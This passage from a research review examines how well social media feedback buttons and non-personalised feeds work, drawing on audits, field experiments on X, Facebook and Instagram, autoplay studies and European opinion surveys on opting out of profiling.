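- **Other behaviour.** The simulated accounts did nothing else while they were pressing, whereas the volunteers kept using YouTube.
- **History.** Each simulated account built up its interest and tried to remove it in under six hours. Many volunteers had presumably used YouTube for years.
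- **Place.** Liu and colleagues took their 88% from the homepage and found no significant effect on the recommendations shown beside a playing video. Mozilla's figure combines the two places. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* also found the controls somewhat weaker beside a playing video.
- **Starting point.** The topics filled between a fifth and just over a third of the simulated accounts' homepages. In Mozilla's group with the inactive button, only about 2.3% of recommendations were bad, so there was much less to remove.

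The two studies therefore mostly measured different things. Liu and colleagues estimated how much a determined user can change the homepage by repeating one action, while Mozilla estimated what happens when people press a button occasionally. Liu and colleagues' results also fit poorly with YouTube's reply, because enough presses of the button nearly filtered out a whole topic.

The two studies also differ on which button works best, and this is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues found "Not interested" the most effective button, while Mozilla found it the least effective. In Liu and colleagues' simulated accounts, "Don't recommend channel" almost eliminated videos from the rejected channels, but similar videos arrived from other channels. In Mozilla's study, "Don't recommend channel" worked best even among pairs of videos from different channels, so the tendency of similar videos to come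 from the same channel does not seem to explain its lead. Liu and colleagues also surveyed American YouTube users, and their answers matched Mozilla's ranking. People who had used the buttons rated "Don't recommend channel" at 4.1 out of 5 and "Not interested" at 3.4.

### Newer evidence from the platforms' own data

Meta can randomly vary how Instagram treats a rejection, which outsiders can't do. In an experiment described by Guo and colleagues, some users kept the existing filter, which removes videos that belong to a rejected interest. For others, the system also lowered the ranking of videos that resembled the rejected interest. In this second group, the share of rejected interests that reappeared was 11.8% lower on the same day and 24.0% lower after four weeks.

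These are relative figures, and the paper doesn't give the starting rate. The share of rejected interests that reappeared on the same day could have fallen from 50% to about 44%, or from 5% to 4.4%. The experiment does show that the existing filter was letting some rejected interests through. For requests, Meta gives an absolute rate. On average, 79.6% of the interests users added produced a matching video later the same day. Without a comparable figure for rejections, users can't tell whether "less of this" works as well as "more of this".

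The Kuaishou records also allow a cruder check that doesn't require judging whether two videos are similar. De Toni and colleagues found that about 8% of users who gave negative feedback later saw a video they had already rejected. A system that honoured each rejection literally would never show the user that video again. The figure doesn't measure the button's overall effect, though, because nobody varied the button at random.

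Less is known about X. Its published code omits weights that outsiders would need to calculate what pressing "Not interested" does to a feed. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* recorded real users' timelines on X, but its purpose was to compare the algorithmic feed with the chronological one.

### Accounts that press more than people do

The simulated accounts rejected videos far more often than most users do. In the TikTok cooking test, the accounts that pressed the feedback button rejected 19 of 400 videos, or about 48 per thousand. On Kuaishou, 71% of users gave no negative feedback in a month, and 60% of those who did rejected at most one video per thousand. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a review of evidence about platforms, cites an internal Facebook analysis in which people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. In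 the same analysis, adding light negative feedback to the ranking raised the share of posts that users considered worth their time, so even rare presses can be useful to a platform.

People may press the buttons so rarely because they have never noticed them or because the buttons are hard to reach. Liu and colleagues found that 44% of American YouTube users didn't know about "Not interested". When Mozilla excluded the heaviest users from its analysis, it found that a one-click button roughly doubled feedback, from 23 to 50 items per thousand videos watched. People who do press may also give up too early. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study, participants used "Not interested" more than any other explicit signal, and one said that the feed adjusts only gradually and needs repeated feedback.

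In other respects, the simulated accounts had a harder task than people do. They rejected one topic without taking up another. When someone rejects fitness and starts watching pottery, the system has something else to recommend, so fitness may fade faster. The accounts also never liked, shared or commented on anything, or followed anyone.

These studies covered seven topics on two platforms, a small sample of what people want to avoid. Recipes, workouts and political channels are fairly easy to label. But someone who wants no more videos about miscarriage, or none that make her feel bad about her body, is rejecting something that can appear in videos on many topics, and a button attached to a single video may be a poor way to convey that. The studies don't show how well the buttons work in such cases.

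The results also go out of date. YouTube has changed since 2022, and according to *2026 YouTube Algorithm Updates* by AIR Media-Tech, a company that works with YouTube creators, Shorts lost its dislike button on 25 June 2026. Liu and colleagues published their code so that others could repeat the test. Repeating the TikTok study may be harder, because copying an account relies on undocumented parts of the app, and TikTok could disable the method with an ordinary update.

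## Field experiments on switching personalisation off

Because simulated accounts have no tastes of their own, researchers have to have real users spend time with a different feed and then question them to learn how turning personalisation off affects people. Political scientists and economists have run the largest of these trials, so most of the results concern political opinions and time spent in the app. Researchers can still use the results on opinions to test whether turning personalisation off reverses the effects a feed has already had.

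### Seven weeks on X

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment without X's involvement, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Of those who finished the study, 76% had been using the default algorithmic feed, "For You", and 24% the chronological feed, "Following".

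The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of which one they had used before, so the study contains two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to their assigned feed for about seven weeks and returning for a final survey, which 4,965 people completed.

| Feed before the study | Assigned to chronological | Assigned to algorithmic |
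|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 626 | 580 |
| Algorithmic | 1,841 | 1,918 |

About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who ran a browser extension that recorded the setting, 89% had the assigned one. The main estimates compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it, so lapses probably make the effects look slightly smaller than they were.

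The next table compares the people who switched with those who started on the same feed and stayed there. The figures are differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
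| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Follows political activists | +2.3 | −0.7 |

The first five differences in the "on" column are statistically significant at the 5% level, and the sixth is just short of it. None of the differences in the "off" column is significant. Switching on raised a broader index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, while switching off lowered it by 0.06, a change that could be due to chance.

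Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own side and the other; the estimates were very close to zero. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that partisan loyalties are too rigid to shift in seven weeks. The changes in opinion that did occur came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

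A small sample does not explain the null result in the "off" experiment, which had three times as many participants as the "on" experiment. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching personalisation on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved them 0.02 in the same direction, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04. The study would have detected an effect of switching off that was equal and opposite to the effect of switching on.

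### Accounts that outlast the algorithm

The browser extension saved the first 100 posts from each of a participant's two feeds. News outlets supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (27%, compared with 22%) and of conservative posts (17%, compared with 15%). According to the researchers, people who see more of these activists start to follow some of them, so the activists' posts still appear in the chronological feed after people switch the algorithm off.

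The contents of participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study fit this account especially well. The researchers examined these feeds even for people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic one. Among participants who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched the algorithm on had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feed than those who had never switched. If they had gone back to "Following", they would have found a different feed from the one they left, as Ruth would after following her twenty trainers.

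The explanation has gaps. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers inferred that sequence from two different groups. Only 2,387 participants let the researchers see which accounts they followed, and 556 of those had started on the chronological feed. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) describes the asymmetry as "very surprising at first", which suggests that the researchers developed the explanation after seeing the result.

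Opinions can also last after the feed stops reinforcing them. Someone persuaded by a crime post in July can remain persuaded in September without seeing it again. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, compare this to asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. They would still speak the language, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. This is called hysteresis, which means that removing a cause doesn't return a system to its earlier state.

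If the accounts people follow sustain these opinions, users could weaken the effect by unfollowing those accounts, but if the opinions have simply settled, no setting will remove them. Gauthier and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. This fits their explanation, because deactivation removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. But it also removes everything else on Facebook and frees time for other activities, and these changes could also have affected polarisation.

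### Were the two groups different from the start?

The 24% on the chronological feed had changed a default, which most people never do, so they may respond differently to a change of feed. They were slightly older than the others on average (51.6 years against 50.1), and more of them were white (82% against 77%) and more had been to college (63% against 56%). They also used X more often and relied on it more for news.

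Gauthier and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they gave some people's answers more weight than others' so that the two groups matched on these characteristics. Switching personalisation on still had an effect, and switching it off still didn't. They then used the same kind of information to predict how likely each participant was to have been on the chronological feed. People with a high predicted chance reacted much like people with a low one, so the asymmetry appeared only when participants were grouped by the feed they had actually used.

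These tests make it unlikely that age or education explains the result. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. Someone who moved to "Following" because he hates posts from strangers might be unusually resistant to "For You" when he is paid to use it, or unusually easy to influence because he has had less practice at ignoring it. Nobody knows which way such differences would shift the result.

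The raw averages offer some support for the idea that influence persists. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on resembled those who had used it all along. They scored 42.5% on the measure of Republican priorities, compared with 43.3% for the long-standing algorithm users and 37.8% for those who stayed on the chronological feed. On Zelensky, the figures were 40.9%, 41.0% and 33.4%. One would expect this if the long-standing users had gone through the same shift earlier and had little further to move. The match could be partly a coincidence, since the groups differ in other ways.

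Persistence therefore seems the more likely explanation, but the experiment doesn't prove it. A cleaner test would assign new users to a feed at random, so that nobody chose their first feed, and switch half of each group several months later.

### What the switch can still do

Among the three-quarters of participants who had been on the default algorithmic feed, seven weeks without it did not change their political opinions. Regulators therefore have little reason to expect a non-profiled feed to reverse a platform's past influence, at least over that period.

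Participants who turned the algorithm off saw more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets and fewer from liberal activists, though this finding is based on the 599 participants who ran the extension at the end. People may also want the switch for reasons unrelated to undoing the algorithm's effects, such as seeing their friends' posts in order.

Timing seems to matter most. If early exposure decides whom people follow, a choice of feed matters more on the day someone joins than five years later. An existing user who wants a fresh start would also have to review the accounts she follows, and a platform could help by marking the ones she first found through its recommendations. Article 38 of the DSA requires nothing like this. TikTok's "Popular feed" partly avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on follows, but its users still keep whatever tastes the personalised feed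 has given them.

The result comes from one platform at one time. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promoted whatever political content was most engaging, which in that setting happened to be conservative. In another setting, the same design could favour the other side. The experiment can't show whether such a shift wrongs the person affected, because that depends on which theory of autonomy one accepts.

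### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

An earlier experiment by Guess and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2023, found no political effect from switching a feed algorithm off. It was part of a large collaboration between academics and Meta. Meta paid for the research and handled the individual-level data, but did not pay the academics and could not veto their findings.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes how Meta invited adult Americans to take part through messages at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds. A random group of volunteers got a chronological feed from late September to late December 2020, while the rest kept their usual feed. Participants answered up to five surveys and let the researchers track their activity.

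*A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* (Savchuk, 2023) reports that users with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. Some of that time went to competitors. Iyer reports that, over the whole study, time spent rose by 36% on TikTok (about two hours) and 20% on YouTube (about five and a half hours). Someone who leaves a ranked Facebook feed for TikTok still gets personalised recommendations.

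Switching to a chronological feed improved the quality of content in some ways and worsened it in others. On Facebook, it increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. The share of content from sources that matched users' politics fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, but the share from opposing sources also fell slightly, because moderate sources took up more of the feed. On X, by contrast, the chronological feed showed much more content from news outlets. The quality of a chronological feed depends on what the followed accounts post.

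None of this affected polarisation, knowledge of the election or turnout. The project's leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said in UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) that they didn't know why. They suggested that three months might be too short, that people had other sources of information, or that the platforms had already existed for too long. The last suggestion fits the later result from X. Everyone in the Meta study had been using an algorithmic feed, so the study could test only the effect of switching it off. On X, switching the algorithm off also had no detectable effect on opinions.

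### The comparison feed that changed midway

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the 2020 election, intended to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but didn't report these changes in their paper.

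In a separate set of data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. By Guess and colleagues' figures, for every 100 untrustworthy posts in a chronological feed, an algorithmic feed of the same length had 59. If the emergency measures had lowered the algorithmic feed's number by 24% throughout the study, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78.

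By that calculation, the algorithm still performs better, but its advantage is roughly halved. The true correction could be smaller, since the drop in views began on 3 November and overlapped with little more than half of the experiment. It could also be larger, because a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, so the calculation is only a guide.

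The criticism is less of a problem for the finding on attitudes. It would matter to that finding if the ordinary algorithm had been polarising people while the emergency version was not, but nobody has shown this. Courthouse News reports that *Science* published the criticism with an editorial and a letter from the original team. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly said it was changing its algorithm, but the researchers had not discussed the change much.

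Gauthier and colleagues did not depend on a platform's cooperation, but X could also have changed its ranking during their seven-week experiment without telling anyone.

### What people lose without personalisation

Users of the chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram left for other apps, which suggests the feed lacked something they wanted. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), a study at Netflix, estimates that ranking titles by popularity alone would reduce engagement by 12%. Going back to matrix factorisation, an older personalised method based on vectors, would reduce it by 4%. These figures come from a statistical model of viewers' choices, which the researchers checked against an experiment that randomly altered recommendations but did not give anyone a popularity feed.

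Viewing would also become less varied without personalisation. Hits do well under any system, while personalisation most helps moderately popular titles that suit some people very well. A newer Netflix experiment, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), similarly reports that better recommendations raised viewing because they replaced poorly matched blockbusters with better-matched titles from the middle of the catalogue. In a trial on a news site, *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) found that readers with personalised recommendations explored a broader range of articles each day than the control group and clicked on less popular ones.

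These findings matter for feeds of popular items, such as TikTok's non-personalised alternative or the lists of most-watched videos that EDRi proposed for YouTube. A user who opts out of profiling to get more variety may get less. She might accept that in exchange for privacy, but the platform ought to tell her about it.

The 12% fall in viewing does not necessarily mean that users were worse off. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, sessions can grow longer while the user gets less out of them. *WatchLens* (2026) shows that a ranking rule can easily lengthen sessions. When 30 people used a video site that recommended clips similar to the one they were watching, their median total viewing time was 1,079 seconds, compared with 700 seconds when the site recommended a more diverse selection. These viewing times do not show which recommendations served them better.

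Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2025) came to a similar view in *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*. They used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and people spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer adverts. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxicity arouses curiosity, and that engagement and welfare don't always go together. Experimenters who want to know what users lose therefore have to ask them, or see which feed they choose after trying both.

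### Taking away autoplay

Researchers have tested autoplay and endless scroll separately from profiling. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) recruited 76 regular Netflix users in the United States, none of whom had ever turned autoplay off. Half of them turned it off for 10 to 17 days. The researchers then asked everyone to request their viewing records from Netflix, which gave an exact history of the study period and the six months before it.

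Without autoplay, people watched 21 minutes less a day on average, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter. The gap between episodes grew by only about 24 seconds. The time between sessions didn't change, so people apparently weren't making up for shorter sessions by coming back sooner. The extra delay between episodes seems to have been enough for some of them to decide to stop, as the model of Kleinberg and colleagues would predict for viewers who are merely hooked.

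Before the experiment, participants generally felt in control of their time on Netflix. This makes the result more troubling, because it suggests that people can feel in control while a default setting adds to their viewing. Participants did not agree that losing autoplay was worth the inconvenience, but they gave their opinions without knowing what the study had found. Netflix put the setting for turning off autoplay only in its browser version, while 92% of participants usually watched on a television. With 38 people in each group, the true reduction in viewing could be much larger or smaller than 21 minutes.

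Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, directly measured how much control users felt they had. In a laboratory, twenty TikTok users aged 21 to 28 logged into their own accounts and tried four versions of the feed for a few minutes each. One version required a tap to start every video. Another stopped after a fixed number of videos until the user chose to load more. The third combined the two, and the fourth was the usual TikTok feed.

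| Version | Average score for sense of control | Average overestimate of time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TikTok | 4.56 | 271 seconds |
| Load more | 4.75 | 277 seconds |
| Tap to play | 5.25 | 200 seconds |
| Both changes | 5.20 | 187 seconds |

Only the two versions with tap-to-play scored significantly higher than ordinary TikTok, but participants preferred the "load more" version, which had made no clear difference. One participant said they open TikTok "to let myself be carried along" and would find tapping for every video frustrating. This kind of delegation also makes the personalised feed hard to condemn outright. A ten-minute laboratory session can't show whether people would get used to tapping or turn the feature off within a day.

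The time estimates are also hard to interpret. Participants overestimated how long they had been scrolling, whereas people who are absorbed in something usually underestimate the time. Monge Roffarello and De Luca suggest that a rapid run of unrelated clips feels busy rather than absorbing. Their evidence on how participants experienced the feed is therefore weaker than their evidence on how participants rated it.

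### Changing the ranking instead of removing it

Switching personalisation off changes many things at once. On X, it removes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, reorders the rest and restores posts from news outlets, so researchers can't tell which change caused a given effect. Re-ranking experiments instead keep the personalised feed and change one part of it.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on X in the summer of 2024. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the researchers' software altered the feeds of 1,256 American users in real time, without X's cooperation. The software moved posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms down the feed for some people and up for others.

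Showing people fewer or more hostile posts changed affective polarisation, which switching between X's own two feeds had not. With fewer hostile posts, people's ratings of their anger while using the feed fell by about 5 points and their ratings of sadness by nearly 4. With more hostile posts, both rose by similar amounts. The researchers found no effect on emotions after the experiment ended. They also found no measurable difference in how many times a day people used X, even when the feed was less hostile.

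In another part of the 2020 project with Meta, researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for more than 23,000 Facebook users. Savchuk reports that this did not change users' political attitudes or how much time they spent on Facebook. Hostile posts may affect people more than like-minded ones, though the two trials also differed in platform, year and length.

These experiments show that people can keep a personalised feed and lose one harmful part of it, which the DSA's non-profiled option doesn't offer. But the researchers decided what to demote. A platform that did the same without asking its users would be making the choice for them, even if it had good reasons.

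### What trials on individual users miss

All the feed experiments on X, Facebook and Instagram changed some users' feeds and left other users' feeds unchanged. A participant with a chronological feed in 2020 still saw posts that her friends had found through Facebook's algorithm and shared. Writers and activists also kept producing what the algorithm rewarded. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that posts selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking made readers feel worse about their political opponents than posts from a chronological feed did. According to the paper, an experiment like that of Guess and colleagues can't capture any effect the ranking has on what people write.

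Such indirect effects can be larger than the direct ones. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an American experiment in which Facebook let users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. It produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw the message and about 280,000 more among their friends. A trial that measured only the first group would have missed most of the effect.

Platforms can reduce this problem by assigning whole clusters of people who often interact to the same version. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes how Facebook did this to test a new way of replying to "stories", which are short-lived posts. The test found effects on story creators that earlier trials, which randomised individual viewers, had not detected well. Outside researchers who recruit a few thousand volunteers across a country have no practical way to assign people by cluster.

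Researchers can also use simulations, though these require more assumptions. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models what would happen if every user had a chronological feed. Engagement falls by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, although it rises in about a third of the runs. Attention also spreads more evenly across the accounts people already engage with. The simulated users can see only prominent accounts they have retweeted before, so the model leaves out the discovery of new accounts, which seems to be what mattered on X.

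Short experiments can also mislead. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and put on weight, so a two-week trial would make smoking look good for them. A chronological feed might also improve with time. Someone who has relied on "For You" for years has had little reason to prune the list of accounts she follows, and that alone could make her first weeks on "Following" dull. If she spent a few months pruning the list, she might prefer the result, or she might give up and go back to "For You".

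The experiments are also weak evidence about tastes like Ruth's, because they measured opinions on Trump, Ukraine and the parties, which people form partly from television, family and work. An interest in fitness videos that came almost entirely from one app might fade faster once the app stopped recommending them, or it might last because it had become a real hobby. To find out, researchers would have to record what people enjoyed before they joined, and keep asking them after they opted out.

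## Surveys and usage figures on the alternatives

Field experiments assign each participant a feed, so they can't show how many people would choose a given feed themselves. Evidence on that comes from polls about what people want and platforms' records of what they use. In one European poll, most respondents wanted profiling off by default, yet trade press reports suggest that few people use the feeds that avoid it.

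### What 61% agreed to

In a YouGov poll of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland, 61% supported having the European Commission turn profiling off by default and 9% opposed it. Three campaign groups, People v. Big Tech, The London Story and the Real Facebook Oversight Board, commissioned the poll, which ran online from 30 April to 7 May 2024. People v. Big Tech announced the result in *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender ...* three weeks before the European Parliament elections, as part of a campaign for the change.

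YouGov's tables, *Social Media Platform*, show that respondents first read that platforms monitor what people read, watch and do across the internet, and use the data "to keep you longer on the platform". They then had to imagine a proposal that "helps reform social media", under which feeds would depend on "the content that users themselves decide they want to see".

This wording makes agreement easy. It includes the companies' motive for profiling but no benefit to users, and it labels the change a reform before respondents give their opinion. The replacement it describes, a feed based on what users decide they want to see, sounds better than any non-profiled feed on offer. TikTok's, for instance, shows popular videos whatever users decide they want to see. The question was also about a rule for everyone, so someone could agree that profiling should be off by default and still turn it on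 for herself.

| Group | Comfortable with profiling | Want it off by default | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 37% | 61% | 9% |
| France | 37% | 67% | 8% |
| Germany | 37% | 51% | 11% |
| Ireland | 36% | 77% | 5% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 58% | 64% | 7% |
| Aged 55 and over | 24% | 61% | 10% |

People's comfort with profiling explains little of their support for the proposal. The Irish and the Germans were equally comfortable with profiling, but their support differed by 26 points. Among people aged 25 to 34, the share comfortable with profiling and the share who wanted it off by default add up to 122%, so at least 22% must have held both views. They may think profiling should be opt-in even if they don't mind it themselves, or they may just have liked the sound of the alternative.

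People v. Big Tech writes that the poll behind the 61% headline figure gave each country equal weight, but equal weighting would put support at 65%. The 61% matches the result of pooling all respondents, half of whom were German. Weighting the countries by population would give about 59%. Support is well ahead of opposition on any of these figures, although a poll of three countries can't represent the whole EU.

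### One in five would opt out

A survey that asked people to choose a feed for themselves found much less enthusiasm. For *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024), Starke, Metikoš and colleagues surveyed 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in October and November 2022, before the DSA obliged the largest platforms to offer a non-profiled feed. They asked which option people would prefer for their social media feeds:

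- Recommendations based on what they had watched or read before: 37.8%
- Recommendations based on the choices of similar users: 18.1%
- Content "presented randomly": 19.4%
- Don't know: 24.7%

The estimate that about 20% would opt out comes from the third line. That share rises to 25.7% if the undecided are left out, and would have been 44% if they had all chosen the random feed.

Few people who dislike profiling are likely to want a random feed. Someone who wants friends' posts in date order might well have picked one of the personalised options instead, so the survey may understate demand for a chronological feed. It may also overstate how many people would act, because ticking a box takes no effort and nobody loses their recommendations by doing it. Starke and colleagues acknowledge this gap between intention and behaviour.

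They also examined who would opt out, excluding the undecided. Attitudes to recommendations mattered most. For each extra point of approval on a five-point scale, the odds of opting out (the number who would, divided by the number who wouldn't) fell by 57%. If 26% of a group would opt out, one more point of approval would lower that to about 13%. One sentence in the paper's results reverses this relationship, but the figures and the conclusion both show that people with negative attitudes opt out more.

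Older people, people worried about privacy and people who distrusted social media were also more likely to opt out, and Germans stood out among the six nationalities. A general belief that social media harms health, democracy or relationships made no detectable difference once the analysis controlled for these other factors. People who used social media more often were slightly less likely to opt out. If that holds in practice, those who leave the personalised feed will account for an even smaller share of viewing than of users.

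A person could agree with the majority in both surveys if she wanted profiling to be off by default but would choose to turn it on. The Point's *Australians want tougher digital duty of care laws* reports a more recent poll, from September 2026, by the Australia Institute, the think tank that runs the publication. In it, 93% wanted the law to make platforms provide a safe online environment and 83% supported fines. Neither result shows how many Australians would give up their personalised feeds.

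### Who holds the usage figures

Platforms can count how many people switch feeds, but outsiders have few of these counts. Social Media Today wrote that most people don't use Instagram's algorithm-free feed, but gave no number. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, 24% of participants already used the chronological feed before the study began. The participants were paid volunteers in one country, so the figure gives only a rough idea of use on X and doesn't measure use on other platforms.

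Even the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has been looking for usage figures. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* quotes a call for tenders from August 2025, two years after the first very large platforms came under the rules. The Commission wanted outside experts to model how people and recommender systems affect each other, and to help it understand "how often users interact with options to better control their recommendations". These options included switching to a non-profiled feed, giving explicit feedback and changing any other relevant setting.

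Since January 2026, Facebook and Instagram have had to keep Dutch users' choice of feed after they close the app. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026) concludes after months of testing that Meta now appears to comply. The number of Dutch users who have chosen the chronological feed since the change would be particularly useful, but neither Bits of Freedom nor Fabbri gives it. Chinese apps have had to offer an opt-out since 2022, so their operators presumably have several years of usage records.

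Any published usage figure would need to specify whether it counts users or visits. Suppose a woman opens Instagram five times a day and selects the chronological feed only on the first visit, and the app resets her choice each time it restarts. A count of the people who used the feed that day would include her, but a count of visits would include only one of her five. Counts of switches also miss people who exercise control by leaving. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, twelve interviewees described giving up an app or switching to another when the recommendations became repetitive or stopped matching their interests. One wanted to let the system "cool down".

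### If people prefer the personalised feed

Low use could mean that people like what they have. The best evidence for this comes from Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, whom Social Media Today quotes as saying that the company tested a feed of followed accounts several times. He said some people were happy with it, but on average participants used the app less and less and reported being less satisfied. Their friends then received fewer likes and messages, he added, and used the app less as well.

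Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, reports that Mosseri told Australian journalists in September that a chronological feed can cut engagement by up to 50%. He argued that companies, brands and publishers crowd out everyone else in such a feed. Constantin replies that lawmakers want people to spend less time on these apps, so the fall in engagement is no argument against chronological feeds. She adds that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it.

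Her reply doesn't address the fall in satisfaction, which is the stronger part of his case. But average satisfaction can fall even when a large minority of users are more satisfied. If a fifth of users gained one point of satisfaction from a chronological feed and the rest lost one, the average would fall by 0.6 points. That would be a good reason not to move everyone to the chronological feed, but it wouldn't justify making the feed hard to find for the fifth who are happier with it.

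*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), an experiment that removed personalisation, found differences of this kind in how people behaved. It divided users into five groups by how much toxic content they had seen beforehand. The most exposed group viewed 23% fewer posts without personalisation and reported spending more time on other platforms. The least exposed group didn't view fewer posts, although their feeds had changed more than those of the people in the middle. Personalisation apparently did little to keep this group scrolling, though they may have enjoyed the new feed less and kept scrolling out of habit.

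People may also prefer the personalised feed to the alternative on offer but not to other possible feeds. In the interview study, people seldom opened the "Follow" page because their main feed already included posts from accounts they followed. Angus, Burgess and Third (2026), in *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, object that a choice between two feeds designed by the platform gives users only limited agency. They suggest feeds that put a user's favourite accounts first or let her choose what the ranking aims for. Usage figures don't distinguish someone who would love such a feed but finds a chronological one dull from someone who is happy with the platform's ranking.

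### If people don't know they have a choice

Starke and colleagues cite studies from 2015 and 2021 in which fewer than half of users in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States knew that a recommender system selected their feeds. People who don't know that software ranks the posts they see have no reason to look for a way to stop it. The designs described earlier make them even less likely to find one. YouTube's menus, for example, include no mention of a non-profiled option. Angus and colleagues describe platforms' existing controls as "often difficult to find, use or understand".

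In the six-country survey, however, awareness had only a modest association with opting out. Each extra point on a five-point awareness scale was associated with 17% higher odds of opting out, which would raise a group's opt-out rate from 26% to about 29%. Explaining recommender systems to everyone might therefore not lead many more people to opt out. But the scale measured whether people knew about algorithms, not whether they knew where to find the opt-out setting, and the survey presented the alternative to every respondent. It therefore could not measure how many people fail to opt out because they don't know they can.

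### If effort and defaults decide

A user may know about the chronological feed and prefer it, but still not bother to select it. Social Media Today argued that use of Instagram's option was low because nobody wants to turn it on at every login. The Dutch judges who ordered Meta to make users' choices persist had a similar concern, which they called choice fatigue.

Mosseri's account offers some support for this reading. He said that many people in Instagram's tests forgot they were in the following feed. If people can forget which feed they have, many will probably keep whichever one the company gives them, so it is risky to treat staying with a default as a choice. Forgetting doesn't show that they were equally happy with both feeds, since average use and satisfaction still fell.

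### Experiments that could separate the explanations

All three explanations could be true of different people, so it would be useful to know how many people each one fits. Platforms could find out by changing one thing at a time for randomly chosen users.

| Change | If people prefer personalisation | If they don't know of the option | If effort or the default holds them back |
|---|---|---|---|
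| Tell them about the option but leave the switch where it is | Little change | Use rises | Little change |
| Shorten the route and keep the choice, for people who already know of it | Little change | Not applicable | Use rises |
| Ask them to pick a feed, with neither selected in advance | Most pick the personalised feed | More pick the alternative | More pick the alternative |
| Make the alternative the default, with a clear and easy way back | Most go back | Many stay | Many stay |

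Randomising the default feed would be especially informative. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of people who start on the personalised feed switch to the chronological one, while 40% of a similar group who start on the chronological feed switch to the personalised one. If switching is equally easy in both directions, about 5% want the chronological feed enough to switch, 40% want the personalised feed enough to switch, and the other 55% keep whichever they are given. The company could truthfully report that 95% of users who start on the personalised feed stay there, but more than half of them would also have stayed on the chronological feed if they had started there.

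Bits of Freedom found that Meta regularly shows different groups two variants of the same screen to see which works best. Meta could use such tests to measure how much the prominence of the switch affects the number of people who choose the chronological feed.

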